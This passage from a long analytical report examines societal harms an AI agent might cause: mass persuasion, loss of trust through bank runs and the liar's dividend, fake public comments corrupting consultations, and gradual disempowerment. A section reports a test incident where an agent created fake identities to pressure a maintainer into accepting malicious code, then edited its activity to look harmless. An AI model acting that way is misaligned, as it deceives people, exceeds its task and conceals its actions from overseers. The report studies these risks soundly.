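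Reach can matter more than persuasive power. During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots that can text with thousands of voters at once (NPR, *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). But in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (cited in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). In the invented referendum, that would be 17,000 people out of a million. Even if a conversation shifted 21% of them, the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, roughly a quarter of what the barely noticeable nudge gains by reaching everyone. An assistant that people already use every day is therefore more worrying than a bot that first has to get people to reply.

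Repetition could make up for fading. Suppose people have one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasts until the next. The total just after each conversation rises from 10 to 14 to 15.6 and levels off near 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect grew from week to week, and participants whose habits exposed them to more than twice as many arguments were no more persuaded. But those arguments were brief asides, so we can infer little from them about repeated long conversations.

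The covert assistant argued against each user's existing opinion, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. Its 1% effect is movement in the assigned direction, and the net change in national opinion could be close to zero. A million human canvassers working for different causes would also partly cancel one another out, but a million copies of one model told to argue for the same side would not.

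A single company can change those instructions for all its users at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was clumsy enough to be widely noticed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could also tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will refuse to argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

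*Competing voices* limit these effects as long as people hear them. In the conspiracy experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. The false report of an explosion at the White House collapsed because people had other sources. A population that got most of its information from one or two assistants would have fewer, and people might check a claim with the same assistant that had misled them.

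### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results but deny that they carry over outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had made the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, each persuaded voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but hardly amounts to control over public opinion.

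The 2026 results strongly support this objection. The covert experiment gave the assistant ten paid conversations per person each week and a topic chosen because it could be raised often, yet it had little effect. More contested subjects come up even less often, with abortion in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one conversation in 10,000.

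Tadepalli adds that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations rose above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far they spread.

This evidence is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point gain from AI, and the party that advertised most may have lost for unrelated reasons. Most of the money also went on one-way advertisements rather than the long conversations that work well in experiments.

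The sceptics' second point is that people choose what they read and can leave a source they dislike. The 2026 evidence supports this point too, but more weakly. Users became less willing to continue with the covert assistant, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, so a covert assistant would lose influence if users noticed its bias. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, where independent auditors could find it. These protections depend on someone checking for covert persuasion and on users having another assistant to switch to.

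The 2026 follow-up partly supports the third point, that effects fade. About 86% of the AI's effect had faded after five to ten months, so one conversation seems unlikely to change beliefs permanently. But the remainder was still detectable after the human persuaders' effect had disappeared, so AI persuasion is not uniquely short-lived. A campaign's effect also needs to last only until the vote, and a referendum can have consequences long after voters have returned to their earlier opinions.

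The experiments may underestimate what a determined actor could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, which told it to be discreet, and did not train it to persuade. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes researchers in Zurich who secretly had GPT-4o post in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. It ranked around the 98th percentile of users, and in some comments it posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Propagandists can use such methods even though ethical experiments can't. However, the forum's members had already offered their attention. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

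The remaining sceptical argument is that opposing campaigns cancel out. None of these 2026 experiments tested this directly, because they compared AI with human persuaders and did not have two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same listener. The results do show that equal access to AI matters, since a side with it would have a large advantage in conversation over a side without it.

Cancellation between rival systems would protect the result of a vote better than it would protect voters' knowledge. If two systems each make many claims and nearly a third of those claims are wrong, support for each side may stay the same while voters pick up errors from both. Voters may also become less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which chatbots reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but failed to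 increase it, even when instructed to.

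## Loss of trust

A population can suffer a serious loss if people stop trusting one another, even if nobody comes to believe anything false. The kind of trust that can collapse suddenly is an expectation about how others will behave, which people hold partly because others hold it too. For example, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects the next person to accept it from her.

Unlike trust in a bank, belief in a particular claim, such as that a bridge is standing, doesn't affect whether the claim is true, so anyone who doubts it can go and look. A bank's ability to pay its depositors next week depends partly on how many of them expect it to pay, so checking how much cash it holds now can't settle the question.

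### One bank, two outcomes

The standard model of such a collapse comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983, reprinted in 2000). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank invests the $100 in projects that return $2 per dollar if held until a later date but only $1 if cashed in early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Cautious people prefer this to owning a project themselves, which would pay $1 early or $2 late, because they get more if they turn out to need the money early.

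If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank takes $32 out of its projects. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which pays the other 75 depositors $1.81 each. They have no reason to withdraw early, since they would get only $1.28. But every early withdrawal leaves less for the people who wait. If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each of the others receives, in dollars,

2 × (1 − 1.28f) ÷ (1 − f)

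until the money runs out.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

Depositors who don't need their money early are better off waiting if they expect fewer than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw early, and better off rushing to the bank if they expect more. If everyone expects a run, everyone runs. The bank can then pay 78 people in full, and the other 22 get almost nothing. Together the depositors receive $100, instead of the $168 they would have received without a run, although the bank started with the same projects and customers in both cases.

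A rumour can decide which outcome occurs even if people don't believe it. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could cause a run even if many readers knew the story was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. For the same reason, banks once benefited from lobbies large enough to keep queues off the street, where passers-by might mistake them for a run.

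Small scares don't start a run in this model. If a rumour leads people to expect 40 early withdrawals instead of 25, waiting still pays $1.63, so the patient depositors stay. But a run is just as stable once people expect it, because someone who thinks that 97% of depositors will withdraw does better by withdrawing too. To stop the run, the bank must convince all the depositors that it will end and make sure they know the others are convinced. Deposit insurance avoids this problem by promising each person the full amount however many others withdraw, so nobody has to guess what the others think.

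Real banks are harder to destroy through a loss of trust. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) distinguishes banks that a run destroys from banks that would have failed anyway. Suppose a bank has $10 in cash and $90 in loans, and owes its depositors $90. It can repay them if the loans eventually bring in at least $80. But if a run would force the bank to close, and closing would destroy a tenth of the loans' value, the loans must be worth about $89 for depositors to be safe. Depositors' expectations therefore decide whether the bank survives only when the loans are worth between $80 and about $89. Below that range the bank fails whatever depositors believe, and above it they have no reason to panic.

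Few failures seem to have fallen in that range. Correia and colleagues review US evidence going back to 1863 and find that banks that failed after runs had been about as weak as banks that failed without them. They estimate that, before federal deposit insurance, 8% of failures involved a run on a solvent bank, assuming that closing a bank destroys no value, or 22%, assuming that it destroys a fifth of the value. Healthy banks also suffered runs, but they usually survived because other banks lent them money, investors added capital, or they temporarily stopped paying out. The Great Depression may be a partial exception, since more banks failed at its height than their earlier weakness would predict.

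### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 combined real losses with a sudden change in expectations. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's report on the failure, found that the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, it had unrealized losses of $15.2 billion on the securities it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its capital of $15.5 billion. More than 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

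On 8 March, the bank's parent company announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. They had requested another $100 billion for 10 March, when California's regulator took over the bank.

The losses were already public. Kupiec (2023) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the bank's regulatory filings made its precarious position obvious, and that at market prices it was probably insolvent by early March. The announcement drew attention to these losses and gave depositors a reason to expect others to withdraw their money. Barr (2023) noted in *Bank Oversight* that many customers belonged to the same network of venture capital firms and technology companies and "essentially acted together", while talk of a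 run surged on social media.

Social media may have made things worse for other banks too. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that the third of banks with the most exposure on Twitter before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Neither losses on securities nor uninsured deposits explained the gap. This is a correlation, and much-discussed banks may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

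On 12 March, the government allowed the deposit insurer to guarantee all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had failed after a run of its own. The guarantee did not reverse the losses on the securities, but depositors at the two banks no longer had to worry about what other depositors would do. The market shock of 2013 ended once people learned that the report of explosions was false, whereas accurate information would not have reassured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank.

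### Why a run is hard to measure

Suppose an AI agent sends the message that starts a run on the bank with 100 depositors. Before anyone withdraws money, the bank still has $100 in its projects, as it would if the agent had done nothing. An impact measure that compares the bank's assets at that moment gives a penalty of zero. It could register the coming loss of $68 if the agent forecast the withdrawals, but the agent would need to know what the depositors expect one another to do, which the bank's accounts don't show.

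Tracking beliefs helps only if designers choose the right ones. Belief in the rumour might hardly change, because people can run without believing it. Counting false beliefs about what other depositors will do would also miss the run, because everyone correctly expects 25 early withdrawals in the calm outcome and 100 in the run. The measure needs to track how many withdrawals people expect, but even that is misleading if the penalty rises in proportion to the change, because a rise from 25 to 55 is harmless by itself, while a further rise to 58 can ruin the bank.

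Trust may not return after the physical damage is repaired. If someone returned the $100 to the bank and the newspaper retracted its story, depositors who still expected a run would withdraw again. A measure based only on whether the bank could regain its old assets would classify the damage as reversible.

### The liar's dividend

People also need to trust evidence, and convincing fakes can weaken that trust even when they fool nobody. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accusations against politicians, half are true. A genuine recording turns up in 100 of the true cases and a convincing fake in 1 of the false ones, so a voter who sees a recording can be 99% sure that the accusation is true (100 ÷ 101). If fakes become cheap to make and turn up in 50 of the false cases, the voter should be only 67% sure (100 ÷ 150).

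This loss of trust can also reinforce itself. If half of the people with genuine recordings keep them private because they expect nobody to believe them, only 50 of the 100 recordings that voters see are genuine. Voters then have even more reason to doubt the recordings they see.

A guilty politician can exploit this doubt by calling a true report fake. Chesney and Citron named the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether the tactic works. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults real reports of embarrassing or insensitive remarks by one of four politicians, two from each party. Most participants read about the remarks, and some saw a video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either made no response, claimed that nobody can tell what is true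 any more, or blamed the story on political opponents. The researchers invented these responses and told participants so at the end.

Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician when the report was written. On average, claiming uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read only the report opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

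The claims mostly failed against video. Neither had a detectable effect in February 2021. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but claiming uncertainty still had no detectable effect. The later experiment ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and more participants had heard of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI). The researchers couldn't determine which of these differences, if either, explained the change. Tools for making fakes have since become much easier to use, so the claims may now work better against video.

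It is less clear whether the claims work by making people doubt the scandal. In three experiments, they had no significant effect on belief in the scandal compared with silence. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%. Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four experiments that compared the claims with silence, but only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

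It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on modern fakes. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation won more support than apologizing and slightly more than a plain denial, but the difference from a plain denial could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be no larger than what liars have always gained from denial. Alternatively, plain denials may have become more believable because people know that fakes exist.

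### Has AI-made content lowered trust?

One of the largest field experiments had mixed results. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. Readers answered 28% of the questions correctly on the quiz that asked them to pick out AI-generated images, and 88% on the quiz that asked where real news photographs had been taken.

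Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in social media platforms and news outlets, including the newspaper itself, fell by about 0.05. Yet they visited the newspaper's website about 2.5% more often over the next three days and were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Campante and colleagues suggest this happened because fakes make every source less reliable but affect careful sources least, so a good newspaper becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives even as people trust it less.

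This result is encouraging, but about 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper. Among light readers, the quiz had no effect on visits. People without a source they rely on might therefore become more suspicious without finding anything better to read. The concern may also be temporary, since a follow-up survey of a different, smaller group in February 2026 found no effect on it.

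In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, so perhaps many of them never paid attention to it.

Labels affect trust when people notice them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content when they believe it is mixed with human work. In such a mixture, readers can also distrust people who wrote without AI.

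These studies suggest that AI content has caused modest declines in trust rather than a collapse, but they are poorly suited to detecting a slow decline that affects everyone. Both groups of German readers had already lived with AI images for several years, so comparing them measures only the effect of one more reminder. The studies also concern articles, images and news outlets, and provide little evidence on whether people now trust one another less.

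### When people should trust less

Lower trust is the right response when a source has become less reliable. The voter whose confidence in a recording fell from 99% to 67% made no mistake. The depositors who left Silicon Valley Bank also had good reasons, and Correia and colleagues suggest that depositors in failing banks have often been too slow to notice trouble.

It is hard to doubt the right things by the right amount. If the voter thought that fakes turned up in 400 of the 500 false cases when the true figure was 50, she would be only 20% sure that each recording was genuine (100 ÷ 500) and would wrongly dismiss most of the genuine ones. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high, so such overreactions are plausible. The German quiz seems to have caused rather indiscriminate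 doubt. Relative to the usual spread of answers, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell about as much as trust in X or Instagram, even though the readers' later visits favoured the newspaper.

An impact measure that penalized every fall in trust would therefore discourage some useful warnings. Suppose an AI adviser had told Silicon Valley Bank's customers about its losses in January 2023. The customers would have trusted the bank less, with good reason, and the measure would have penalized the adviser. An adviser that kept them calm with false assurances would have avoided the penalty. Exempting true statements doesn't fully solve the problem, because an accurate warning about a weak but solvent bank could start a run and ruin it.

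## Corrupted decision processes

Societies make many of their most important choices through formal procedures, such as elections, trials and public consultations. These procedures can fail badly even when every rule stays in force. A collective decision has four parts: the *inputs* that people consider, the *judges* who consider them, the *rule* that combines the judges' views, and the *outcome*. In a criminal trial, the inputs are testimony and records, the judges are the jurors, the rule may require all twelve to agree, and the outcome is a verdict.

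A decision process is corrupted, as the term is used here, when its outcome no longer depends on the facts in the way its designers intended. For example, someone can corrupt a trial by forging a record, which changes the evidence, or by threatening a juror, which changes how the juror decides. The court still follows its rules, so this can be harder to notice than a change to the rules themselves, such as abolishing juries. A process can become corrupted without anyone intending it, and it may still reach the right outcome by luck.

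### What a majority needs to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much better a group can judge than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether a bridge is safe. Each is right with probability p, and they err independently, so one person's mistake makes the next person's no more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 people are, which has the probability

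P = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters it is right about 99.9% of the time, because independent mistakes largely cancel out.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting makes a group less accurate than its members when each member is slightly worse than a coin toss. At p = 0.45, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. Misleading inputs that reduce each voter's accuracy by ten percentage points can therefore turn a reliable electorate into one that is reliably wrong, even though every ballot is genuine and the count is correct.

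Losing independence does similar damage but is less obvious. Suppose 21 of the 101 voters stop judging for themselves and copy one adviser, who is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, but the copiers are now right or wrong together, so the majority is right only about 58% of the time. The other 80 voters split 44 to 36 on average in favour of the right answer, and when the adviser is wrong, the copiers' 21 votes usually outweigh that lead of eight.

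| 101 voters, each right 55% of the time when judging alone | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently | 84% |
| 10 copy an adviser who is right 55% of the time | 75% |
| 21 copy that adviser | 58% |
| All copy that adviser | 55% |
| 10 copy an adviser who is wrong on this question | 46% |
| 21 copy an adviser who is wrong on this question | 7% |
| All judge independently, but someone adds 10 fake votes for the wrong answer | about half |

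A larger electorate does not protect against a wrong adviser whom many voters copy. If a share f of voters copies the adviser and the rest are each right with probability p, the right answer gets about (1 − f) × p of the vote, which falls below half when f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is about 9% at p = 0.55 and about 29% at p = 0.7, so better judges can tolerate more copying.

These figures exaggerate the danger of an AI adviser in some ways. People rarely copy advice outright, and the experiments on persuading voters found much smaller shifts. Voters who read the same newspapers never erred independently, so the 84% was already optimistic. Many elections also depend on what people want, which has no right answer for a majority to find. And a good adviser can help. If all 101 voters copied one who was right 90% of the time, they would do better than by judging independently. But they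 would all make the same mistakes, and anyone who controlled the adviser would control the vote.

### A false ledger in a working court

The British Post Office scandal shows that false inputs can corrupt decisions even when the judges are honest. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, had to account for their takings through Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025), bugs in Horizon sometimes produced illusory gains and losses in branch accounts. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

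The Post Office treated the missing money as real, and courts convicted people of stealing it or of falsifying their accounts. The inquiry put the number of people prosecuted and convicted in the period it examined at about 1,000, according to The Independent. Scottish Legal News reports in *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* that more than 10,000 people, many of them never prosecuted, are seeking redress, and that at least 13 deaths may have been suicides connected with the scandal.

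Horizon was an ordinary accounting system with no AI in it, and the courts kept their usual rules. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. This rule made matters worse, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence and a sub-postmaster could hardly produce it. In Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), Williams says senior people at the Post Office knew about Horizon's bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate."

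More jurors would not have helped. Condorcet's jury theorem requires jurors' errors to be independent, but jurors who all trust the same false ledger make the same error. Even if they reason independently, adding more of them makes the jury more certain of what the ledger supports, which differs from what happened at the branch.

Accounting software that is rarely wrong can still lead courts to convict mostly innocent people. Suppose that in a chain of 10,000 branches, 20 managers steal each year and the software reports a false shortfall at 80 other branches. An expert could honestly tell a court that the software reports no false shortfall at more than 99% of branches, yet 80 of the 100 managers with reported shortfalls are innocent. The jury needs to know how often software errors cause shortfalls compared with theft, and only someone who sees the faults across all the branches can tell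 them.

The truth also came out in roughly this way. A single unexplained shortfall looks like theft, but 555 sub-postmasters together sued the Post Office in the High Court. A shared software fault explains hundreds of shortfalls much better than hundreds of separate thefts do. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. By then people had served prison sentences, gone bankrupt or died.

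The false entries were a few digits in a database. Horizon was a catastrophe for the people it ruined but not for Britain as a whole, where the courts and press could still correct the error after many years. A society whose courts, banks and welfare offices all relied on one faulty system might have no other records to check it against.

### Counterfeit public opinion

A public consultation is easier to corrupt than a trial because anyone can contribute to it, often without proving who they are. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by the New York Attorney General's office, described by Arbel (2021), found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

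Both sides benefited from fake comments. About 8.5 million came from a repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. Broadband companies paid more than $4 million to firms that were supposed to collect comments from real people, and Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that investigators found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. Most of the fake comments on the other side came from one college student in California, who apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

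The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably had little to do with it. Its chairman already favoured repeal, and the two sides had similar numbers of fakes. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, also point out that US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments, and that a high count can hide the few that contain useful information. But the fakes did destroy a source of information about public opinion. Anyone who wanted to know what the roughly 4 million genuine commenters thought had to find their comments among 18 million fakes.

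An agency can sometimes filter out fake responses before they affect a decision. Britain's health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping and flagged 90,835 of them as coming from bots, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Nearly all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Even if every genuine respondent had supported the restrictions, a simple count would have shown about three-quarters of responses opposing them. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's method or find out who sent the responses. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so producing them didn't require an AI system that can write.

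The most consequential recent case in which comments may have been written by AI comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air-quality regulator considered rules to charge fees on gas heaters and so encourage a switch to electric ones. It received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, when an agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the regulator had estimated the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

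A consultant had arranged the emails through CiviClick, which calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Some looked very odd. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies. Two people confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it.

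It is uncertain whether AI wrote the emails, whether most of them were fake, and whether they changed the result. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, and Planning Magazine reports that the regulator did not conclude that it had. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, which they probably weren't, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the senders knowing nothing about the emails. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court. Still, the vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, and agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it.

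A 2026 case has somewhat stronger evidence of machine-made comments, but their influence is less clear. A proposed US rule would have made transgender people list the sex assigned to them at birth on gun-purchase forms. The Advocate's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* reports that comments were overwhelmingly negative until thousands of supportive ones appeared, and that Assigned Media found signs of machine generation in 96% of the supportive comments. These signs can be misleading, because real supporters may copy a template or use a chatbot to help them write.

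Crude methods remain common. Close to 12,000 comments supported a 2026 Labor Department plan to let retirement savings flow into private equity and cryptocurrency. Bloomberg found that they all followed five templates and that some carried the names of dead people (The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*). They arrived in nearly equal numbers each day for a week and then stopped, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*. A language model could easily have written 12,000 different comments, and a slightly more careful sender could have varied the timing. Investigators would then have had to rely on finding the people named on the comments, which is slow and may bring few replies. The California regulator received only five when it tried this.

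The Labor Department said that it considers the substance of a comment, not how many people make the same point. That policy reduces the effect of fake numbers, but an agency that ignores numbers because they might be fake also ignores how many genuine critics it has. An elected board has good reasons to care how many people a rule would anger. AI-written comments making thousands of plausible arguments could also overwhelm an agency that reads only for substance.

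### An agent that invented its own supporters

In all these consultations, people decided to deceive an institution and used software to do it. In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code.

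The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent tried to corrupt the inputs to the decision by making it look as if other people wanted the change, much as the fake commenters did. It left the decision rule alone, so a person still had to approve the code. The attempt failed because the maintainer judged the code and not the number of people asking for it, which is also the defence the Labor Department describes. A tired maintainer with a hundred requests to review might have given in, and AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

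AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Many of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent thought it was acting in a fictional scenario.

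Even so, the incident shows one way an institution might come to harm. An agent with no grudge against a software project and no political aim could still fake the opinions of the project's users if someone's approval would help it finish a task. The proposed code could have caused damage later if the maintainer had accepted it, but the social part of the attack consisted of opening accounts and sending messages, which millions of people do every day.

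### Institutions that no longer need people

A court can reopen a case if it discovers that a ledger was forged, and an agency can discard comments it finds to be fake. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, however, describes how institutions might stop serving people without any fraud to discover.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that people keep institutions responsive to their interests in two ways. They do it explicitly by voting, protesting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly because institutions can't function without them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers and police officers who obey orders, and officials who carry out its policies. It therefore has reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them, even if it cares little about their welfare. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more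 than the explicit kind, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without it.

AI could remove governments' dependence on people piece by piece. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, governments can live on taxes from AI companies' profits and lose a reason to invest in their citizens. If AI systems run much of the police and army, a government no longer has to worry that its forces will refuse an order. If AI systems interpret and apply the law, fewer human officials can use their discretion to prevent an absurd or cruel result. None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power; a ministry may automate its paperwork just to save money.

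The best existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their income from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their citizens. The paper cites research suggesting that such governments are less answerable to their people and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state funded mainly by AI profits might resemble them.

Decision processes could be corrupted while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In Condorcet's terms, the votes of 500 members of parliament who all consult one system may reflect little more than one independent judgment. An observer who checked that the members were legally elected and their votes correctly counted would find nothing wrong.

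The main objection is that people would notice the process and use their remaining powers to stop it. They would still have the vote during most of it, and losing a job doesn't reduce a vote's legal force. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work and usually receive more from the state than they pay in, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them. Norway is a different kind of counterexample, since it earns large sums from oil and remains a stable democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Today's democracies would enter an age of AI with strong institutions too.

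Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance in one area can fail because of pressure from another. Voters may want to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. A country that limits AI may fall behind rivals that don't. People can't rely on the economy, the state and culture to keep one another in check, because any of them can also make the others worse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence laws and social attitudes for decades. Even a sensible remedy, such as state support for people who have lost their jobs to AI, may create a new weakness by giving the state economic power over voters who once had some over it.

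This reply shows that noticing might not be enough, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Tobacco is an awkward example for it, since many countries eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money. On the other side, the examples of pensioners and Norway are less reassuring than they seem. Pensioners spent decades as workers, and their votes count in societies where most adults expect to grow old themselves. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and can't run its hospitals or army without them. Both examples suggest that voting can protect people the state doesn't need, but only in countries that still need most of their people. Nobody has observed the case the argument is about.

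The speed and extent of AI progress also matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. The paper's prediction of *permanent* disempowerment depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything institutions need them for.

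Like Christiano's worry that the world may drift off the rails, the argument describes many steps that each look reasonable, so people would need some way to measure the process to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, since people can't influence laws they can't understand. But these figures would also rise if AI helped a government serve its citizens better. A legislature that used AI to write more precise laws might produce longer ones, and a court that used it to clear a backlog might give people justice sooner. The paper lists as an open research question how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Voters with different answers could see the same figures rise and disagree about whether to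 intervene.

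## Measures based on the state of the world

The most direct way to measure an agent's impact is to count every difference between the world after it acts and the world as it would otherwise have been. At the level of physics, this comparison includes everything, even beliefs, since people store them physically in their brains. The difficulty is adding up the differences.

### Physical distance

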